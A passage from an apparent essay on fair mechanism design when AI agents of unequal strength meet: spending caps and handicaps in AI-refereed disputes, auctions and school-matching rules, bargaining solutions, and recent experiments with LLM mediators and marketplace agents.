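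The loose cap reduces total effort from 800 units to 632 but raises the total cost, because the party with the higher costs does a larger share of the work. The customer now has a better chance and so works harder, at $4 a unit, which costs more than the firm saves. The fall in total effort is consistent with Chowdhury and colleagues, who report that caps never raise it in a contest of this kind.

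A spending cap can raise total effort in a winner-takes-all contest where the side that spends most is certain to win. In *Caps on Political Lobbying* (1998), Che and Gale studied such a contest between two lobbyists. Suppose a favourable law is worth $400,000 to one lobbyist and $100,000 to the other. Without a cap, the second lobbyist often stays out, and the two spend $62,500 in total on average. If the law caps each at $49,000, the first can no longer outbid the second, so both always spend the full $49,000, for a total of $98,000.

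Che and Gale (2006), replying to later criticism, also stress that a cap can give the prize to the party that values it less. In this example, the lobbyist who values the law more wins 87.5% of the time without the cap and 50% with it. A cap below $31,250 would still have reduced total spending. Chowdhury and colleagues describe a laboratory experiment with a similar pattern, in which mild caps raised total effort more than strict ones did.

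An AI judge that always sides with the better-argued brief, however small the difference, would resemble the lobbying contest, so its operator should be especially careful with loose spending caps.

Caps also help whichever side the referee already prefers. *Politician preferences and caps on political lobbying* (2006) models a politician who favours one lobbyist, and finds that a cap always benefits that lobbyist, whether strong or weak. If an AI judge has a slight bias towards companies, a strict page limit makes it harder for the customer to overcome that bias. The operator should test the judge for bias before tightening the limit.

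A real cap doesn't limit "units of work" but something that the referee can count:

- **Pages or words** are the easiest to check. They limit how much the firm can say, but its twenty agents can still write twenty drafts and submit the best one.
- **Time** limits favour whoever can do more in a day, which is usually the firm.
- **Money** is hard to trace, since the firm can charge the work to another department or do it before the dispute starts.
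- **Computing power** is measurable only if the parties work on the referee's own system. Even there, a better model achieves more with the same amount.

The rule closest to the tight cap in the table would require both sides to use the same model and computing budget on that system. The system should accept only documents and facts, and write the arguments itself, so that the firm can't submit briefs it has prepared elsewhere.

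How a cap is enforced matters as much as where it is set. Kaplan and Wettstein, in *Caps on Political Lobbying: Comment*, point out that teams in American sports leagues with salary caps routinely exceed them by paying a luxury tax or calling part of a salary a signing bonus. They argue that a cap has no effect if exceeding it only makes spending gradually more expensive. An AI referee should therefore refuse to read anything past the page limit, rather than charge a fee for extra pages that only the firm could easily afford.

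Even a limit set for each disputed point can stop a party from proving a good case. The referee should therefore extend the limit for both sides when a party shows what it had to leave out.

### Estimating the gap

To use a weight of 4, a referee has to establish that the gap between the parties' capabilities is 4. General model rankings and past win rates are poor guides to that gap.

A better method is to replay closed disputes, as in the swapped-agent test, but with a single agent writing both sides of each case from the same evidence. Suppose the firm won 63 of 100 original cases and wins 30 of the replays. Its odds fell from 63:37 to 30:70, a factor of about 4, and in the contest model that factor is the correct weight.

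This estimate is rough, however. If the two sets of decisions were independent, the 95% margin would run from about 2.2 to 7.2, though using the same cases twice should narrow it somewhat. In a dispute that the firm should win 30% of the time, it would win 44% of the time with a weight of 2.2 and 19% with a weight of 7.2. The factor is also an average over many customers, including retired lawyers and people who can barely read the contract.

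A more basic objection to using the estimate is that the operator doesn't need a weight. If it can produce an evenly argued version of an old case, it can do the same with a new one and have the referee decide from that version. Replays seem more useful for checking whether the referee's other measures have worked.

### Hidden strength and fronts

A weight also gives parties a reason to look weak, which an AI agent can do by writing clumsily on request. Suppose a customer in a $4,000 dispute has an agent as good as the firm's, so both sides have costs of $1 a unit. Without a handicap, the customer wins half the time and gains $1,000 on average after costs. If the referee wrongly believes the gap is 4, the customer wins 80% of the time and gains $2,560 on average, which is $1,560 more.

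Judging strength from earlier rounds creates the same temptation. Chowdhury and colleagues discuss contests in which the organiser sees who wins the first round, then favours one player in the second. Favouring the loser makes both players try less in the first round, because winning it carries a penalty. The organiser may also favour the wrong player. If a referee gave the firm the weight of 4 by mistake, the firm's chance of winning an even case would rise from 80% to 94%.

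Any adjustment is safer if it depends on facts that are hard to fake, such as whether a party is a consumer or a company. Consumer law already works this way. This approach helps a few consumers who don't need it, but it gives no party a reason to write a bad brief on purpose.

Category rules encourage parties to use fronts. Suppose two equally able firms are in dispute, and one transfers its claim to a company with one employee and no agents but keeps its own agents working on the case. If the referee gives the small company a weight of 4, the claim's chance of success rises from 50% to 80%.

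The referee should therefore ask who pays for the agent, who instructs it and who will keep the money, and treat that person or company as the party when it decides about a handicap. In the Polish case, the party would fairly clearly have been the company that bought consumers' claims and kept half of what it recovered. A consumer association that lends a customer an agent for free is different, because the customer keeps the money. The borrowed agent still narrows the gap between the two sides, so the referee should reduce any handicap to match.

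### Losing the incentive to improve

The drawback of that reduction is that the customer gains nothing from a better agent if the weight always matches the gap. In the model, they then win 50% of even cases and gain $1,000 after costs, whether a unit of work costs them $4 or $1. Without a handicap, cutting that unit cost from $4 to $1 would raise their average gain from $160 to $1,000.

The firm also loses its incentive to improve its case. There is no harm in its paying less for persuasive prose, but it might also stop paying for better records. A referee that uses a weight should therefore apply it to arguments but not to documents or recordings.

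Evidence from other fields is less discouraging than the model's predictions. Chowdhury and colleagues found little sign that people in the advantaged group perform worse when an organisation reserves places for others. In one US field experiment that imitated university admissions, disadvantaged pupils used a practice website more than twice as much under a quota as under rules that ignored race. But these pupils could win the prize only by studying, and the quota did not shrink as they improved.

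An operator could copy that feature by fixing the weight for each type of party a year in advance. A customer who found a better agent would then keep the benefit, but one who closed the gap completely would win 80% of even cases until the next review. A tight cap on the amount of work causes less trouble here. Under the 160-unit limit, a customer who cuts their costs from $4 to $1 a unit saves $480, and the odds stay even.

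## Auctions and matching between participants of unequal skill

A referee that handicaps the stronger side of a dispute has to estimate how strong that side is. A rule-setter can sometimes avoid making that estimate by choosing a procedure in which skill gives no advantage, whether AI agents are bidding for advertising space or families are applying for school places.

One participant in an auction or matching market may value the good more than another, or be able to pay more for it. For example, an advertising slot might bring a chain of shops $2,000 and a corner shop $500. A participant may also be better at strategy, such as guessing the lowest bid that will still win. If the slot is supposed to go to whoever values it most, only the first kind of difference is relevant to who should get it.

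A bidder can win an auction by wanting the good more or by having more money, and the bids don't show which. If a good should go to whoever needs it most, the rule-setter should probably avoid money. It could give everyone the same number of points to bid with, or use a matching rule like those cities use to assign school places.

### A handicap that serves the seller

Auction theory has a well-known handicap for the bidder who values the good more. *Optimal Auction Design* (Myerson, 1981) derives the auction that earns a seller the most on average when the bidders know their own values but the seller doesn't. Suppose the weaker bidder's value *w* is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and the stronger bidder's value *s* anywhere from 0 to 2, both in thousands of dollars. The good is worth nothing to the seller.

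The seller gives each bidder a priority level and sells to the bidder with the higher one. When values are spread evenly like this, the priority is twice the bidder's value minus the highest value that bidder could have had. That is 2*w* − 1 for the weaker bidder and 2*s* − 2 for the stronger. The stronger therefore wins only if

2*s* − 2 > 2*w* − 1, which means *s* > *w* + 0.5.

A weaker bidder who values the good at 0.8 (priority 0.6) beats a stronger one who values it at 1.2 (priority 0.4). The seller keeps the good if both priorities are negative, so the minimum price is 0.5 for the weaker bidder and 1 for the stronger.

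The winner pays the lowest value it could have reported and still won, so neither bidder gains by lying. If the values are 0.8 and 1.5, the stronger bidder wins and pays 1.3. Without the handicap and the minimum prices, it would have paid 0.8. Myerson explains that the handicap discourages strong bidders from understating high values. The seller sometimes sells to the bidder with the lower value in order to charge the higher-value bidder more at other times.

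The averages for this example, in dollars, are:

| Rule | Stronger bidder wins | Weaker bidder wins | Seller's revenue | Weaker bidder's gain | Value of the good to its final owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No handicap | 75% | 25% | $417 | $83 | $1,083 |
| Handicap of $500 | 50% | 50% | $542 | $208 | $1,021 |
| Handicap and minimum prices (Myerson's optimum) | 44% | 31% | $646 | $73 | $917 |

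The optimal auction raises the seller's revenue by more than half but leaves the weaker bidder slightly worse off than an auction with no handicap. The handicap alone would help that bidder a lot, but the minimum price removes this benefit and leaves the good unsold in a quarter of cases.

Myerson's handicap suits his aim, which is revenue, but an AI referee shouldn't use it as a fairness measure. It moves the good away from the party that values it most, and a platform that takes a percentage of each sale has an obvious reason to recommend it.

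### What bid preferences for small firms cost

Governments use similar handicaps to direct business to small firms. California gives small firms a 5% preference when they bid for state-funded road contracts. If the lowest bid from a large firm is $1,000,000, the state subtracts $50,000 from each small firm's bid before comparing them. A small firm that bid $1,040,000 would win, and the state would pay it the full $1,040,000.

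Marion (2007), in *Are bid preferences benign?*, compared these contracts with federally aided ones, which had no preference. The state's costs were 3.8% higher with the preference. Marion attributes the increase to large, lower-cost firms bidding less often. By his estimate, each extra dollar that went to small firms wasted 27 cents. If the large firms had kept bidding as before, a 5% preference would have been close to the best level.

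*Bid Preference Programs and Participation in Highway Procurement Auctions* (Krasnokutskaya and Seim, 2011) found a smaller cost. In a model fitted to 2002–2005 contracts, California's preference for small firms changed the state's costs by no more than 1.5%. It moved between 5% and 12% of profits from large firms to small ones on typical projects, although it changed the winner in only 5% of projects. California wanted small firms to get 25% of the money, but they got about 15% because the contracts they won were mostly small.

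Accounting for firms' decisions about whether to bid can reverse which firms an auction should favour. Krasnokutskaya and Seim calculated which preference would minimise the state's costs for one common type of project. It was a discount of about 20% for small firms if the same firms always bid, but a discount of 50% for large firms if firms could decide whether to bid.

A study of US timber auctions found a more favourable result. The US Forest Service reserves some timber sales for small firms. Athey, Coey and Levin (2013), in *Set-Asides and Subsidies in Auctions*, estimated that reserving a sale reduced its efficiency (the value of the timber to the winner, less the costs of entering) by 17% and its revenue by 5%. They then simulated opening every sale to all firms while charging winning small firms only their bid divided by 1.06. In the simulation, small firms got as much timber as before,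 prices were 4% higher on average, and large firms lost less than 2% of their profits.

These results come from simulations, but the model, which Athey and colleagues estimated from unrestricted sales alone, predicted prices and the number of bidders in the reserved sales to within about 5%. The subsidy probably works better for timber than for roads because large mills value big tracts of timber much more than small loggers do. The Californian road builders had more similar costs, so a handicap had a smaller gap to correct.

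A rule-setter that wants to help small participants should therefore prefer a modest subsidy to a closed market, check who stops bidding, and be open about its purpose. A legislature or the market's owner should decide whether small firms deserve a larger share. An AI referee that made that decision unprompted would be taking a side.

### How Boston stopped rewarding strategy

The second gap, in strategic skill, has a neater solution, which is to use a strategy-proof rule. Under such a rule, no participant can do better than by stating its true preferences, so this is the best strategy for a family with a brilliant adviser and for a family with none.

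Boston's public schools adopted such a rule in 2005. Pathak and Sönmez (2008), in *Leveling the Playing Field*, describe the old rule, which had assigned more than 75,000 students since 1999. Each family ranked the schools. In the first round, each school considered only children whose families had ranked it first, and admitted them in order of priority, which depended on things like living nearby or having a sibling there. Those places were final. In the second round, schools with seats left considered the remaining children whose families had ranked them second, and so on.

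This made it risky to rank a popular school first. In an invented example, three families apply to three schools that have one seat each. All three families like Oak best, then Elm, then Ash. The Coles have the highest priority at Oak. The Archers have the highest priority at Elm, followed by the Bells.

If everyone is honest, the Coles get Oak in the first round, the Archers get Elm in the second, and the Bells are left with Ash. But suppose the Bells know how the rule works and rank Elm first. They get Elm in the first round, while the Archers lose Oak to the Coles. Elm is full by the second round, so the Archers get Ash despite having the better claim to Elm.

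The replacement, deferred acceptance, differs by keeping every place provisional until the end. If the Bells still rank Elm first, Elm holds the seat for them for now. When Oak turns the Archers down, they apply to Elm, which takes them and drops the Bells because the Archers have priority.

| Rule | What the Bells rank first | Archers get | Bells get | Coles get |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old rule | Oak (honest) | Elm | Ash | Oak |
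| Old rule | Elm (strategic) | Ash | Elm | Oak |
| Deferred acceptance | Oak or Elm | Elm | Ash | Oak |

Real families behaved like the Bells and the Archers. The West Zone Parents Group, with about 180 members, advised parents to rank an undersubscribed school first, or to follow a popular first choice with a "safe" second. Nearly 20% of students listed oversubscribed schools as their top two choices, and 27% of those students got no school on their list. Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and colleagues found that many unassigned students could have had one of their listed schools if they had ranked the schools differently. They say this was a critical argument in Boston's decision to change.

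Pathak and Sönmez proved that, in their model, honest families effectively lose their priority to strategic families at every school the honest families don't rank first. Strategic families do at least as well under the old rule as under the new one, if they coordinate on the outcome that is best for them. That may explain why the leader of the parents' group opposed the change.

Their model also bears on whether an AI referee should instead give everybody a good agent. If one honest family learns to play strategically, it does at least as well as before, while the families that were already strategic do no better and may do worse. If every family plays strategically, for example because the city has paid for an expert adviser for each one, no family does better than it would by filling in its form honestly under the new rule, deferred acceptance.

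But a strategy-proof rule doesn't help every honest family. Under the old rule, an honest family that ranks a school first gets ahead of honest families that rank it second. The new rule removes this advantage. In *Playing on a Level Field*, Babaioff, Gonczarowski and Romm (2020) found that in large markets where many students share the same priority, many honest students may prefer the old rule and many strategic ones the new. The case for the new rule is that it stops rewarding skill, even if some honest families lose by it.

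### Auctions that ordinary people can play

The best-known strategy-proof auction is the second-price auction, in which everyone submits a sealed bid and the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. If a lamp is worth $100 to you and the best rival bid is $60, you pay $60 whether you bid $100 or $61. Bidding more than $100 can only change the outcome by making you win at a price above what the lamp is worth to you. If you bid less than $100, you may lose the lamp at a price you would gladly have paid.

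In an auction where the winner pays its own bid, by contrast, an agent that has worked out its rival's limit bids $61 where a less informed one may bid $90, so its skill saves it $29. Free haggling rewards skill in a similar way. In Project Deal, users with the better model paid less for the same items.

People often fail to see when honesty is their best strategy, and *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* (Li, 2017) offers an explanation. In a second-price sealed-bid auction, a bidder who values the item at $10 might consider bidding $11. They can imagine winning with that bid and paying $6, and they can also imagine bidding $10 and losing. To see that bidding $11 is still a mistake, they have to compare the two bids against each possible set of rival bids.

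An ascending auction, in which the price rises until only one bidder is left, doesn't require bidders to reason through what others might do. If a bidder values the item at $10 and the price is $8, quitting gets her nothing, and staying in until $10 can't leave her worse off. Li calls a rule obviously strategy-proof if, from the first point where honesty and any alternative differ, the worst result of honesty is at least as good as the best result of the alternative.

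He tested this on students in groups of four. Some groups bid in sealed second-price auctions and others in ascending ones. Both formats should produce the same price if everyone plays well, so he measured how far the actual prices were from it. He also had students divide four cash prizes, whose values everyone could see. In one version, students submitted a ranked list of the prizes. A computer then went through the students in order of a random priority score and gave each one the highest-ranked prize still available on their list. In the other version, each student picked a prize when their turn came.

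| Measure | Strategy-proof rule | Obviously strategy-proof rule |
|---|---|---|
| Average price error, rounds 1–5 | $8.04 | $3.19 |
| Average price error, rounds 6–10 | $4.99 | $1.77 |
| Prize games with a wrong outcome | 36% | 7% |

The prize game result is more striking because the best list just puts the prizes in order of value, yet 29% of the lists contained errors. When Li raised the top possible prize from $1.25 to $15 and had participants play only once, 40% of the games with lists still went wrong, compared with 8% of the games without them.

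Li's explanation may be incomplete. *Obviousness around the clock* (Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch, 2022) replicated the auction experiment and added intermediate formats. Watching a price clock rise and learning when rivals dropped out both improved people's bids. Being able to bid as the price rose, which makes honesty obvious in Li's sense, had no significant effect by itself. The ascending auction is still the better choice for inexperienced bidders, but the reason might be the information it gives them.

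Ascending auctions also require less trust in whoever runs them. In a second-price auction, an AI referee that sees a sealed bid of $100 could invent a rival bid of $99, and a bidder who suspects this has a reason to bid less. The referee could invent rivals in an ascending auction too, but a bidder still does best to stay in until the price reaches what the item is worth to it.

A rule should be simple even if participants are told that it is strategy-proof (that they cannot gain by misreporting their preferences), partly because organisers have made that claim when it was false. According to *Designing Simple Mechanisms* (2024), Google wrongly told advertisers that they could do no better than bid their true value in its ad auctions. An operator that makes this claim about an AI referee's auction should have it checked independently.

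### Advantages that remain under honest bidding

A strategy-proof rule protects people who know what they want, but it doesn't help others work out what they want. One family may visit twelve schools and study their exam results, while another ranks the three it has heard of. Both lists are honest, but the first family will probably end up happier with its school. Priority can also depend on money, since a family that can afford it may move closer to a good school.

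In auctions, the corresponding advantage is better information about the good. Myerson distinguishes two reasons why bidders' values may differ. Their tastes may differ, so that one bidder enjoys a painting more than another bidder does, or one may know something about its quality, such as whether it is an old master or a copy.

A second-price auction works well when bidders differ in taste, but it can hurt less informed bidders when others know more about the item. Suppose a dealer's agent can tell from a photograph that a used van has a bad engine, and a customer's agent can't. The customer tends to win the bad vans, because the dealer bids high only for the good ones. No payment rule fixes this, so the rule-setter should reduce the information gap itself, for example by requiring an inspection report that every bidder can read.

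Suppose one buyer and one seller each privately know what an item is worth to them, and either value might be higher. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no rule can then guarantee every worthwhile trade if taking part is voluntary and no outsider puts in money. The buyer has a reason to understate its value and the seller has a reason to overstate its own, and the payments needed to keep both honest exceed what the trade can fund.

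The loss can be substantial. Suppose a bicycle's owner and a possible buyer each value it at between $0 and $100, independently and with every value equally likely. The best such rule lets them trade only when the buyer's value is at least $25 higher than the owner's. This captures 84% of the possible gains but loses 44% of the worthwhile trades.

Even that rule is not strategy-proof, because honesty is the best strategy only if each side expects the other to be honest and knows the range of the other's values. The rule-setter could instead fix a price of $50 and let both sides say yes or no. Nobody can gain from skill then, since there is nothing to negotiate, but only 75% of the possible gains are achieved. In this example, making skill irrelevant loses nine percentage points of the gains, which seems acceptable in a market where a dealer's agent would otherwise haggle with a thousand amateurs.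 The rule-setter also has to pick a sensible price, since very few bicycles would be sold at $90.

### AI agents in designed markets

AI agents should in principle be good at following strategy-proof rules, because they can read the rules and don't get nervous. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino, 2026) tested this in markets with five agents on each side, such as job seekers and companies. In some markets the agents negotiated freely for up to 30 rounds. In others they submitted rankings to one of five matching rules, including deferred acceptance and Boston's old rule.

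The matching rules generally gave better results than free negotiation. They wasted fewer chances to make someone better off at nobody's expense, and left fewer pairs who would both have preferred each other to their assigned partners. The agents also reported their preferences honestly much more often than people do. (In an earlier experiment with human subjects, 45% to 55% were honest under deferred acceptance.)

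Top trading cycles, a rule in which participants swap priorities, is strategy-proof, meaning that no participant can gain by lying about their preferences. However, the agents weren't always more honest under it than under a modified form of deferred acceptance that is not strategy-proof. Hoshino and colleagues told every agent all the others' preferences, which makes manipulation easiest, so agents in a real market may be more honest still.

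Similarly, *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (2025) reports that auction designs rank in the same order with AI bidders as with human ones. If those designs include the ones Li compared, a simpler auction would protect both people with weak agents and people with no agent.

Free bargaining also wastes time that a designed market can save. In their supply-contract experiment, Liang and Xu found that agents reached a deal 98.9% of the time and got 95.4% of the possible gains before accounting for delay. But they took about three rounds on average, while ideally rational bargainers would have needed 1.25. After accounting for delay, only 66.2% of the gains were left, compared with 96.4% for the rational benchmark. A rule that settles the price in one round would avoid most of that loss and remove the advantage of the side that can wait longer.

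*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), from Microsoft, is the most detailed test of market design with agents of different strength. In its simulated market, customers' agents looked for a restaurant or a contractor, questioned the businesses' agents, and paid for an order. A customer benefited only if the order met every requirement, and benefited more if it cost less.

The quality of the search tool strongly affected the weaker models. When the market gave each customer's agent the three best matches, two small open-weight models came close to the leading commercial models of the time. When the agents had to search by keyword themselves, the small models fell noticeably further behind. So a rule-setter can narrow a capability gap by doing the hard part of the task for everyone, without knowing whose agent is weak. This doesn't help every weak agent, though. A third open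 model, Qwen3-14b, did badly in both conditions, partly because it sometimes stopped before paying.

When Bansal and colleagues raised the number of search results from three to a hundred, customers' total benefit fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (set to do very little reasoning) and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. The drop was smallest with the oldest of these three models, so although newer models may cope better with long lists, a customer can't assume that a newer agent is safer.

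All the models also tended to accept the first offer they received, which made a fast reply 10 to 30 times as valuable to a business as a good offer. A large firm can buy speed more easily than a small restaurant can, and a customer's agent that takes the first offer never sees the offers it missed. The rule-setter can remove this advantage with little effort by holding all offers until a deadline, putting them in the same format, and delivering them together in random order.

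Before the market opens, the operator can apply the swapped-agent test to the finished design by giving one user in a trial run the strongest model available. If that user's results improve, the rule still rewards skill, and the strong agent's transcripts should show how it gained.

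## Proposing settlements between unequal parties

A rule-setter can fix a price or choose an auction, but a mediator can only propose a settlement. A party that rejects the proposal gets its disagreement point, which is whatever it would have without a settlement. A party that would do well without one can hold out for good terms, so an AI mediator that treats both sides alike may propose a settlement as unequal as the parties are.

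### How to split $100

Suppose a firm holds $100 that a customer wants back, and the law entitles the customer to $70 of it. If they don't settle, the customer will win $40 on average in arbitration but spend $40 on the case, while the firm will spend almost nothing. The disagreement point is therefore $60 for the firm and nothing for the customer. Settling saves the $40 in costs, so they have the full $100 to divide.

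Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, gave the standard formula for such a division. It takes each side's gain over its disagreement point, multiplies the two gains, and picks the split with the largest product. If *F* is the firm's share and *C* is the customer's, it maximises

(*F* − 60) × (*C* − 0), where *F* + *C* = 100.

With an 80–20 split, each side gains $20 by settling, and the product of their gains is 20 × 20 = 400. The product is only 300 for a 70–30 or 90–10 split. No other split gives a higher product than 400, so the firm gets $80 and the customer $20. Nash showed that the gains are always equal when the parties can pay each other in money and every dollar is worth about the same to them.

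The formula is the only one that meets four conditions, which Kıbrıs (2008) explains in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*. First, no other available option would make one party better off without making the other worse off. Second, if the parties' positions are interchangeable, they get the same. Third, the units used to measure each party's satisfaction don't affect the outcome. Fourth, removing options the parties didn't choose doesn't change their choice.

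Nash also assumed that the two sides are equally good at bargaining, so the firm's extra $60 comes entirely from its disagreement point.

Kıbrıs notes that one can read a formula like this as a forecast of what bargainers will agree to, or as advice to an arbitrator about what they should get. Nash meant it as a forecast. A mediator that uses it as advice assumes the disagreement point is fair, which depends on where the $60 comes from. If the owner of a bicycle could sell it to someone else for $60, a buyer who values it at $100 has no complaint about paying $80. But half of the firm's $60 is money the law gives to the customer.

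The formula also gives less to a party that fears ending up with nothing. Suppose the customer is short of cash, so the first few dollars matter most and quadrupling the money only doubles its value to them. The customer's share falls from $20 to $13.33. In Kıbrıs's example, a country negotiates with the European Union over the tariff it may charge on European goods, and the same change in its attitude to risk cuts the tariff from a half to a third.

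Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky published the main alternative in 1975. Their solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could gain without pushing the other below its disagreement point. Here that maximum is $40 for both sides, so each gains $20 and the split is again 80–20.

The two solutions differ if the firm's contract caps refunds at $20 and the disagreement point stays the same. The Nash solution still gives the customer $20, because the cap allows it. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives the customer $13.33, because the most the customer could gain is now half the most the firm could gain. Under that solution, a firm could therefore lower its settlements with a cap that it never has to enforce.

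| What the customer gets | Basic case | Customer is short of cash | Contract caps refunds at $20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | $20 | $13.33 | $20 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | $20 | $15.28 | $13.33 |
| Award based on legal entitlement | $70 | $70 | $70 if the cap is void, otherwise $20 |

Only the award depends on the merits, and only an arbitrator can impose it. If a mediator proposed that the firm pay $70, the firm would keep $30, half of the $60 it expects to keep by refusing.

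### Settling the $4,000 dispute

In the contest model with equally good cases and no handicap, the average gain after costs was $2,560 for the firm and $160 for the customer. Those gains are the disagreement point in the $4,000 dispute.

Settling saves the $1,280 that the two sides would have spent. Nash's formula splits this saving equally, so the customer gets $800 and the firm keeps $3,200. These amounts are 20% and 80% of the stake, the same as each side's chance of winning. The settlement therefore preserves the firm's entire advantage, even though the formula treats both sides identically.

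A mediator could try a handicap. Kıbrıs describes a version of Nash's formula with a weight for each side's bargaining power, and a mediator could set the weights to favour the customer. But weights affect only how the parties share the $1,280. Even if the customer got all of it, they would have $1,440, and the firm would refuse to pay any more. Changing what happens without a settlement has a much larger effect:

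| What happens if they don't settle | Customer's settlement under Nash's formula |
|---|---|
| Arbitration in which the firm has the better agent | $800 |
| Arbitration in which both sides have equally good agents | $2,000 |
| Accurate arbitration, and the customer is right | $3,800 |
| Accurate arbitration, and the customer is wrong | $200 |

(The last two rows assume that arbitration costs each side $100 and reaches the right result 95% of the time, and that both sides know who is right.)

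An operator who wants fair settlements should therefore start by improving the arbitration that follows a failed mediation. If the firm expects the arbitrator to ask for the recording and review the clause on written notice, it will offer more to a customer with a good case and less to one without.

### Is a mediator responsible for a fair result?

Mediators were debating their duty to weaker parties long before AI. In *Environmental Mediation and the Accountability Problem* (1981), Lawrence Susskind, who taught planning at MIT, argued that a mediator should be responsible for the fairness of the result. He was writing about disputes over things like dams and power plants, where an agreement can hurt people who aren't part of the negotiations. He thought the mediator should make sure that somebody represents those people and that the agreement is as fair and stable as possible.

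Joseph Stulberg replied in the same year, in *The Theory and Practice of Mediation*, that such a duty would destroy the mediator's neutrality. Parties tell a mediator things in confidence because the mediator has no stake in the terms. If the mediator wants a particular kind of result, a party that expects to lose by it has good reason to keep quiet or leave. Stulberg's mediator can still explain each side's position to the other and tell a party that its demands are unrealistic.

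The legal scholar Owen Fiss argued against settlement in *Against Settlement* (1984). He wrote that a poorer party may accept too little for three reasons: it can't work out what a court would award, it needs the money now, or it can't afford to keep litigating. Fiss accepted that wealth also affects trials, but a judge can work against the imbalance, for example by asking questions that a party's lawyer missed, whereas bargaining takes it as given. He also objected that a settlement leaves the law unexplained. If the firm settles with every customer who challenges the clause on written notice, the other customers will never learn that it is void.

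Stulberg's objection is persuasive against a mediator that privately pushes the firm to pay more because it is rich. It is weaker against measures that address Fiss's three reasons openly and apply to both sides. An AI mediator could give both parties the same forecast of the arbitration result and explain the reasons for it. The firm could probably buy such a forecast anyway, as one side in a construction dispute already can with the AAA's simulator. The operator could also pause collection of the money while the case is open and make arbitration free for the customer.

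None of this requires the mediator to decide what a fair settlement would be. Susskind's concern still matters, but the operator is better placed to act on it, because it can see many cases at once. Suppose customers with strong phone evidence win $3,600 on average when they go to arbitration but settle for $1,300. The mediator is then helping them to give up good claims, even if every one of them agreed freely. (Some gap is normal, since the customers who settle may have weaker cases or value a quick result.)

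### Improving a deal that both sides have made

*LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (Yang and Nyarko, 2026) tests an AI mediator that starts work only after the parties have reached a deal, an idea the negotiation theorist Howard Raiffa proposed in 1985. A buyer who urgently needs something hides this while the price is being negotiated, because the seller would charge more. Once the price is binding, the buyer can safely reveal the urgency, and a mediator may discover that the seller wants a quick sale too.

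In January 2026, 344 people recruited online negotiated the sale of a web domain in pairs. One person played the seller, a geography teacher who had bought the domain by mistake, and the other played the buyer, a small business owner. Each participant earned $3 plus a bonus of up to $3 for a good agreement. In half of the experiment, the pair's deal was final. In the other half, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 then interviewed each side privately for three minutes and drafted a replacement deal, which took effect only if both sides accepted it.

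Both sides accepted in 65 of 75 pairs, or 87%. In nine pairs only one side accepted, and in one pair neither did. Participants who had the AI's help rated their satisfaction with the final agreement at 5.64 on a 7-point scale, compared with 4.90 for the others. They also thought the agreement was fairer.

The AI kept the price the same in 73 of its 75 proposals and lowered it in the other two. It added terms that people had left out, such as when the buyer would pay and who would handle the transfer. Only 12 of the 75 original deals had any terms besides the price, while all 75 proposals had them.

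This is a much better record than earlier software had. Yang and Nyarko cite a 2016 study in which only 21 of 163 pairs whose deals left room for improvement ended up improving them. Those pairs had to reopen negotiations themselves, while the AI did the drafting and asked only for a yes or no.

The satisfaction figure probably overstates the value of the new terms. The comparison group had no interview, so some of the difference may come from the attention the interviewed group received, or from having been told to expect "win-win" improvements. Yang and Nyarko also didn't score the agreements objectively, so the 87% shows that people liked the proposals, but not necessarily that the proposals made them better off.

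Yang and Nyarko did not study unequal parties, but between such parties, the rule that both must consent makes the first deal the disagreement point for the second. A party therefore cannot end up worse off, in its own judgment, than under the first deal, but it also cannot recover what it lost in that deal.

Suppose a weak negotiator sells a domain for $1,000 when a skilled one would have got $4,000. If the AI proposes $2,500, the buyer will refuse. If it proposes faster payment and help with the transfer, worth $100 to each side, both will accept. The seller is $100 better off and probably happier, but doesn't recover the $3,000 they lost on the price.

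The same would happen if the customer in the $4,000 dispute had a good claim but settled for $1,200. The AI might add terms requiring payment within five days and written confirmation that the contract is over, but the customer would still be $2,800 short. A mediator meant to affect the settlement amount has to act before the parties sign.

Consent also protects people less when they can't judge the new terms. In Project Deal, users couldn't reliably tell whether they'd had the better agent. A customer might accept a replacement with a clause giving up all other claims against the firm, so an agent on the customer's side should explain each change before the customer answers.

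### AI mediators in angry disputes

Disputes are often more hostile than sales. *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (Hale and Gratch, 2026) uses a role-played dispute over a basketball jersey that a buyer ordered for a sick nephew. The buyer says it is the wrong jersey, the seller says the buyer misread the listing, and each has posted a bad review of the other. They argue about a refund, the reviews and apologies. A human played the seller and GPT-4o played the buyer. Some pairs had an AI mediator built on GPT-5, some had a novice human mediator, and some had no mediator.

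| Result | AI mediator | Human novice | No mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disputes | 55 | 50 | 59 |
| Ended without agreement | 47% | 58% | 54% |
| Mediator suggested a trade-off, as a share of its chances to speak | 38% | 7% | – |

The differences in the first outcome could easily be due to chance. The AI was clearly better at calming people down. The sellers' negative emotion, which another AI scored from 0 to 1, fell from 0.24 to 0.18 after the AI mediator's messages and did not change significantly after the human mediator's. The AI may also have helped the parties find more valuable agreements when they cared about different things, but this result narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.056).

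Calming a customer doesn't necessarily mean treating them better. If they are angry because the firm is keeping money it owes them, a mediator that soothes them into accepting $800 has served the firm. In the experiment, both sides scored zero if either walked away, so neither had a better alternative than the other. The results therefore can't show what the AI would do for a party that badly needs to settle. The AI also tends to suggest terms, which brings it closer to what Stulberg worried about, since whoever drafts the compromise influences who gives up what. There is still no comparison with trained mediators.

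In *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation*, Bergen and Kraus (2026) used professional mediators only to prepare people before a mediation. Thirty-eight students prepared for a dispute with two fictional roommates over chores, guests and quiet hours. By the students' own ratings, a system built on GPT-4o prepared them about as well as the professionals did.

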